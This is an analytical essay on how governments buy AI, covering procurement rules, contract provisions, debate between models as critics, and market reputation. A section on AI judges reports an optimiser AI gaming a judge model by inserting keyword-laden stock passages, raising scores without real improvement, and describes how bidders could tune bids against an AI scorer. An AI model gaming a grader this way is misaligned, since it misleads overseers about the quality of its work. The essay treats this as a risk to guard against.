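Rules can make sellers disclose what buyers would not think to ask about. The General Services Administration, which arranges contracts for the whole US government, proposed a rule on AI purchases in June 2026 after revising an earlier draft. It would require suppliers to follow "unbiased AI principles" and disclose some of the intermediate steps behind an AI's output. It would also extend obligations to the companies whose models those suppliers use.

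The GSA's rule was still a proposal in August, and it had drawn more than 75 comments by that month's deadline. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) describes objections from Palantir, Nvidia and Microsoft. Nvidia argued that the rule would exclude freely downloadable models, because their publishers may have no relationship with the government and could not meet the obligations. Palantir asked the GSA to withdraw the rule. These companies have an interest in lighter rules, but a requirement that nobody can meet would leave agencies with fewer products to compare and no better information about them.

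American states often ask little of their AI vendors. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) examined AI contracts in California, Florida and Utah and found that 77% of provisions were standard boilerplate. Only 5.3% concerned transparency, and 2.4% concerned fairness and accountability. A count of provisions does not measure their strength, since one strict clause can protect a buyer better than twenty vague ones. Some of the contracts last a decade or more, so an agency could go years without a protection it left out.

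The organisation recommends that states require a fact sheet from every AI vendor. Disclosure helps only if buyers act on it, and participants in the simulated market often didn't, even when they could identify the one good system. A fact sheet would be more useful if it gave the same few error rates for every product, measured in the same way. States also share contracts that one of them has negotiated, so a bad contract could harm many small agencies, and one good set of tests could protect them all.

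In Britain, many public bodies buy AI without comparing bids. Good Law Project's *Public bodies hand out AI deals for £500m without competition* (2026) counts more than 280 such deals since July 2024, including the Ministry of Defence's £12 million contract with the start-up Adarga for a military AI platform. Good Law Project is a campaign group, and its figures come from a firm that searched contract descriptions for AI-related words. The largest contract is for training civil servants, partly in AI, rather than for an AI system. The law did not require a tender for 60% of the contracts in the data, because they were below thresholds that range from £207,720 for local councils to £5,193,000 for defence and security works.

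In a tender, the buyer hears from rival vendors who understand the technology and have a reason to point out one another's faults. This does not guarantee a better choice, and Ontario's tender gave little weight to accuracy. A buyer who awards a contract directly loses the rivals' criticism and should at least run a trial first.

### Giving the buyer a critic

Researchers have tested whether AI models can act as critics for a judge who knows less than they do. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues asked people questions about stories they were not allowed to read. Two models that had the text argued for opposite answers, and a tool confirmed which of their quotations were genuine. People chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. When weaker models acted as judges, the debate raised their accuracy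 from 48% to 76%.

Later results are less consistent. Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in 2024 that debate helped AI judges when the debaters could read a text that the judges could not, but that results were mixed on other tasks, such as mathematics. In the 2026 DeepMind experiment described earlier, a critic kept a model's accuracy from declining during training, but also learned to win by writing at length.

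Khan's judges could be sure that a quotation was real, an advantage that buyers often lack. A buyer can get a similar advantage by asking a rival bidder or a second model to criticise a proposal, and counting only objections that anyone can check, such as a test case the product gets wrong or a missing page in the contract. Debate fails if neither side has the relevant facts. For example, two models cannot work out how often an alarm goes off on a hospital's wards without the hospital's data.

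Good AI advisers may close much of the gap in expertise between buyers and sellers. A small clinic can already ask a leading model how many trials to run, what a warranty should cover or why an accuracy figure means little without a base rate. A non-expert can often follow the answer, even if they would never have thought of the question. AI advisers also weaken Wentworth's objection that choosing a consultant is as hard as choosing a product. Independent organisations have good reason to test an adviser that millions of people can use, and a buyer can try it on past purchases whose results are already known.

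An AI adviser may miss a product's errors because it would make the same ones itself. Suppose that a product gives wrong answers 10% of the time and that an independent adviser catches 80% of them. Then 2% of all answers would be wrong without the buyer knowing. Now suppose that the adviser uses the same underlying model as the product, and so misses half of the errors and catches 80% of the rest. The share of undetected wrong answers would rise to 6%. Using an adviser from a different company should reduce this problem, though models from different companies can share mistakes too.

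### When AI judges the bids

If a buyer uses AI to score bids, rather than to help them think, sellers can learn to tailor their bids to it. The US Defense Department already uses AI to help evaluate bids. Robles reports that in 2026 a company sued over a $450 million Army contract, alleging that the Army had used AI inappropriately to make the award. Even if true, the allegation would not show that the winner had written its bid to suit the software.

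Wahi's work with contract-review agents shows how a bidder might do this. One AI judged whether an agent's explanations matched those of human reviewers, and another, the optimiser, rewrote the agent's instructions to raise the agent's score. The judge gave higher scores to explanations that contained certain words, so the optimiser added an instruction to begin every explanation with a stock passage full of them. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no better at finding faults in contracts.

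The optimiser could try many versions and see their scores, while a bidder usually submits once. But if an agency uses a commercial model and publishes its criteria, a bidder can have the same model score hundreds of drafts and submit the best. Keeping the agency's exact instructions to the model secret would make this harder. The evidence also comes from one developer's systems, and none of the tests involved bids.

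The judges also made mistakes without any encouragement. One gave 4 out of 5 to a code library that contained live passwords and silently discarded every error, and it praised the discarding of errors as defensive programming. Another failed an agent for missing a stray semicolon, even though the agent had correctly reported an illegal three-year term with automatic renewal. Because these judges favor appearances, they could also overrate a bidder's polished document.

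In Wahi's tests, four rounds of rewriting an AI judge's scoring guide did not improve its agreement with reference scores for 54 collections of code. Having the judge give its reasons before its score raised exact agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%, but this was a gain of only five collections, and another model had produced most of the reference scores.

Wahi's main recommendation is to let fixed checks overrule an AI judge, but never the reverse. In a tender, an AI could list the accuracy claims in each bid and the evidence for them. A fixed rule would exclude any product that had not passed the buyer's own trial, so persuasive wording would help a bidder very little.

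### When markets correct themselves

Buyers have less need for elaborate precautions with the kinds of AI where many customers can notice bad quality and leave. Those customers stop paying for a tool that does not work, warn others about it and switch to a competitor, so a company that wants to last has to be reliable.

Suppose that a reliable seller earns 40 a year from each customer, while an unreliable one saves money on quality and earns 60. Each year, one customer in five leaves for unrelated reasons, so the reliable seller keeps a customer for five years on average and earns 200. Customers of the unreliable seller also leave when they notice the poor quality. If a share d of them do so each year, the seller's average earnings per customer are

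60 / (1 − 0.8 × (1 − d))

| Customers who notice and leave each year | Unreliable seller earns | Reliable seller earns |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 65 | 200 |
| 12.5% | 200 | 200 |
| 5% | 250 | 200 |

The market rewards reliability if more than one customer in eight notices that a product is unreliable and leaves each year. If long contracts keep half of those who notice from leaving, more than one in four has to notice.

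Dictation software, image generators and translation for people who speak both languages should easily pass this test, so their buyers can mostly rely on a free trial and a monthly subscription. Programming assistants pass it for faults that stop a program from running, but not for hidden security holes. Sepsis alarms, summaries of patients' charts and forecasts of war probably do not pass, because few users find out which outputs were wrong. This pattern fits the laboratory market for credence goods, where competition lowered prices and increased trade but did not make the market more efficient unless sellers were liable.

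A buyer that only has to send its requests to a different model can switch easily, but switching is hard when staff, records and other software depend on one supplier. Many hospitals were slow to replace Epic's original sepsis model, even though they did not have to change supplier. Low introductory prices can also make buyers dependent. Dudley compares the discounts that AI companies now offer US agencies with a "free" security upgrade that Microsoft gave government customers, and warns that buyers end up paying for such offers.

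CGD asks whether contracts tied to a benchmark could let governments change providers as AI improves, and whether benchmarks are too volatile for this. Mantell and Stewart give some reason for caution. Epoch had just reviewed eight benchmarks and judged one sound and three flawed, but had too little information to judge the other four. A contract could instead use the buyer's own secret test cases and let the buyer leave without penalty if the product's results fall below an agreed level.

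Reputation can work even for credence goods if someone tests the products and publishes the results, as University of Michigan researchers did for Epic's alarm. One hospital's test can inform hundreds of others, but the hospital that pays for it gets only a small part of the benefit. Buyers will therefore run too few tests unless they share the cost. Some software licences also forbid customers from publishing performance tests. Lawyers call this a DeWitt clause, after a computer scientist whose database tests displeased the software company Oracle in the 1980s. Buyers can spot such a clause without any expertise and ask the vendor to remove it.
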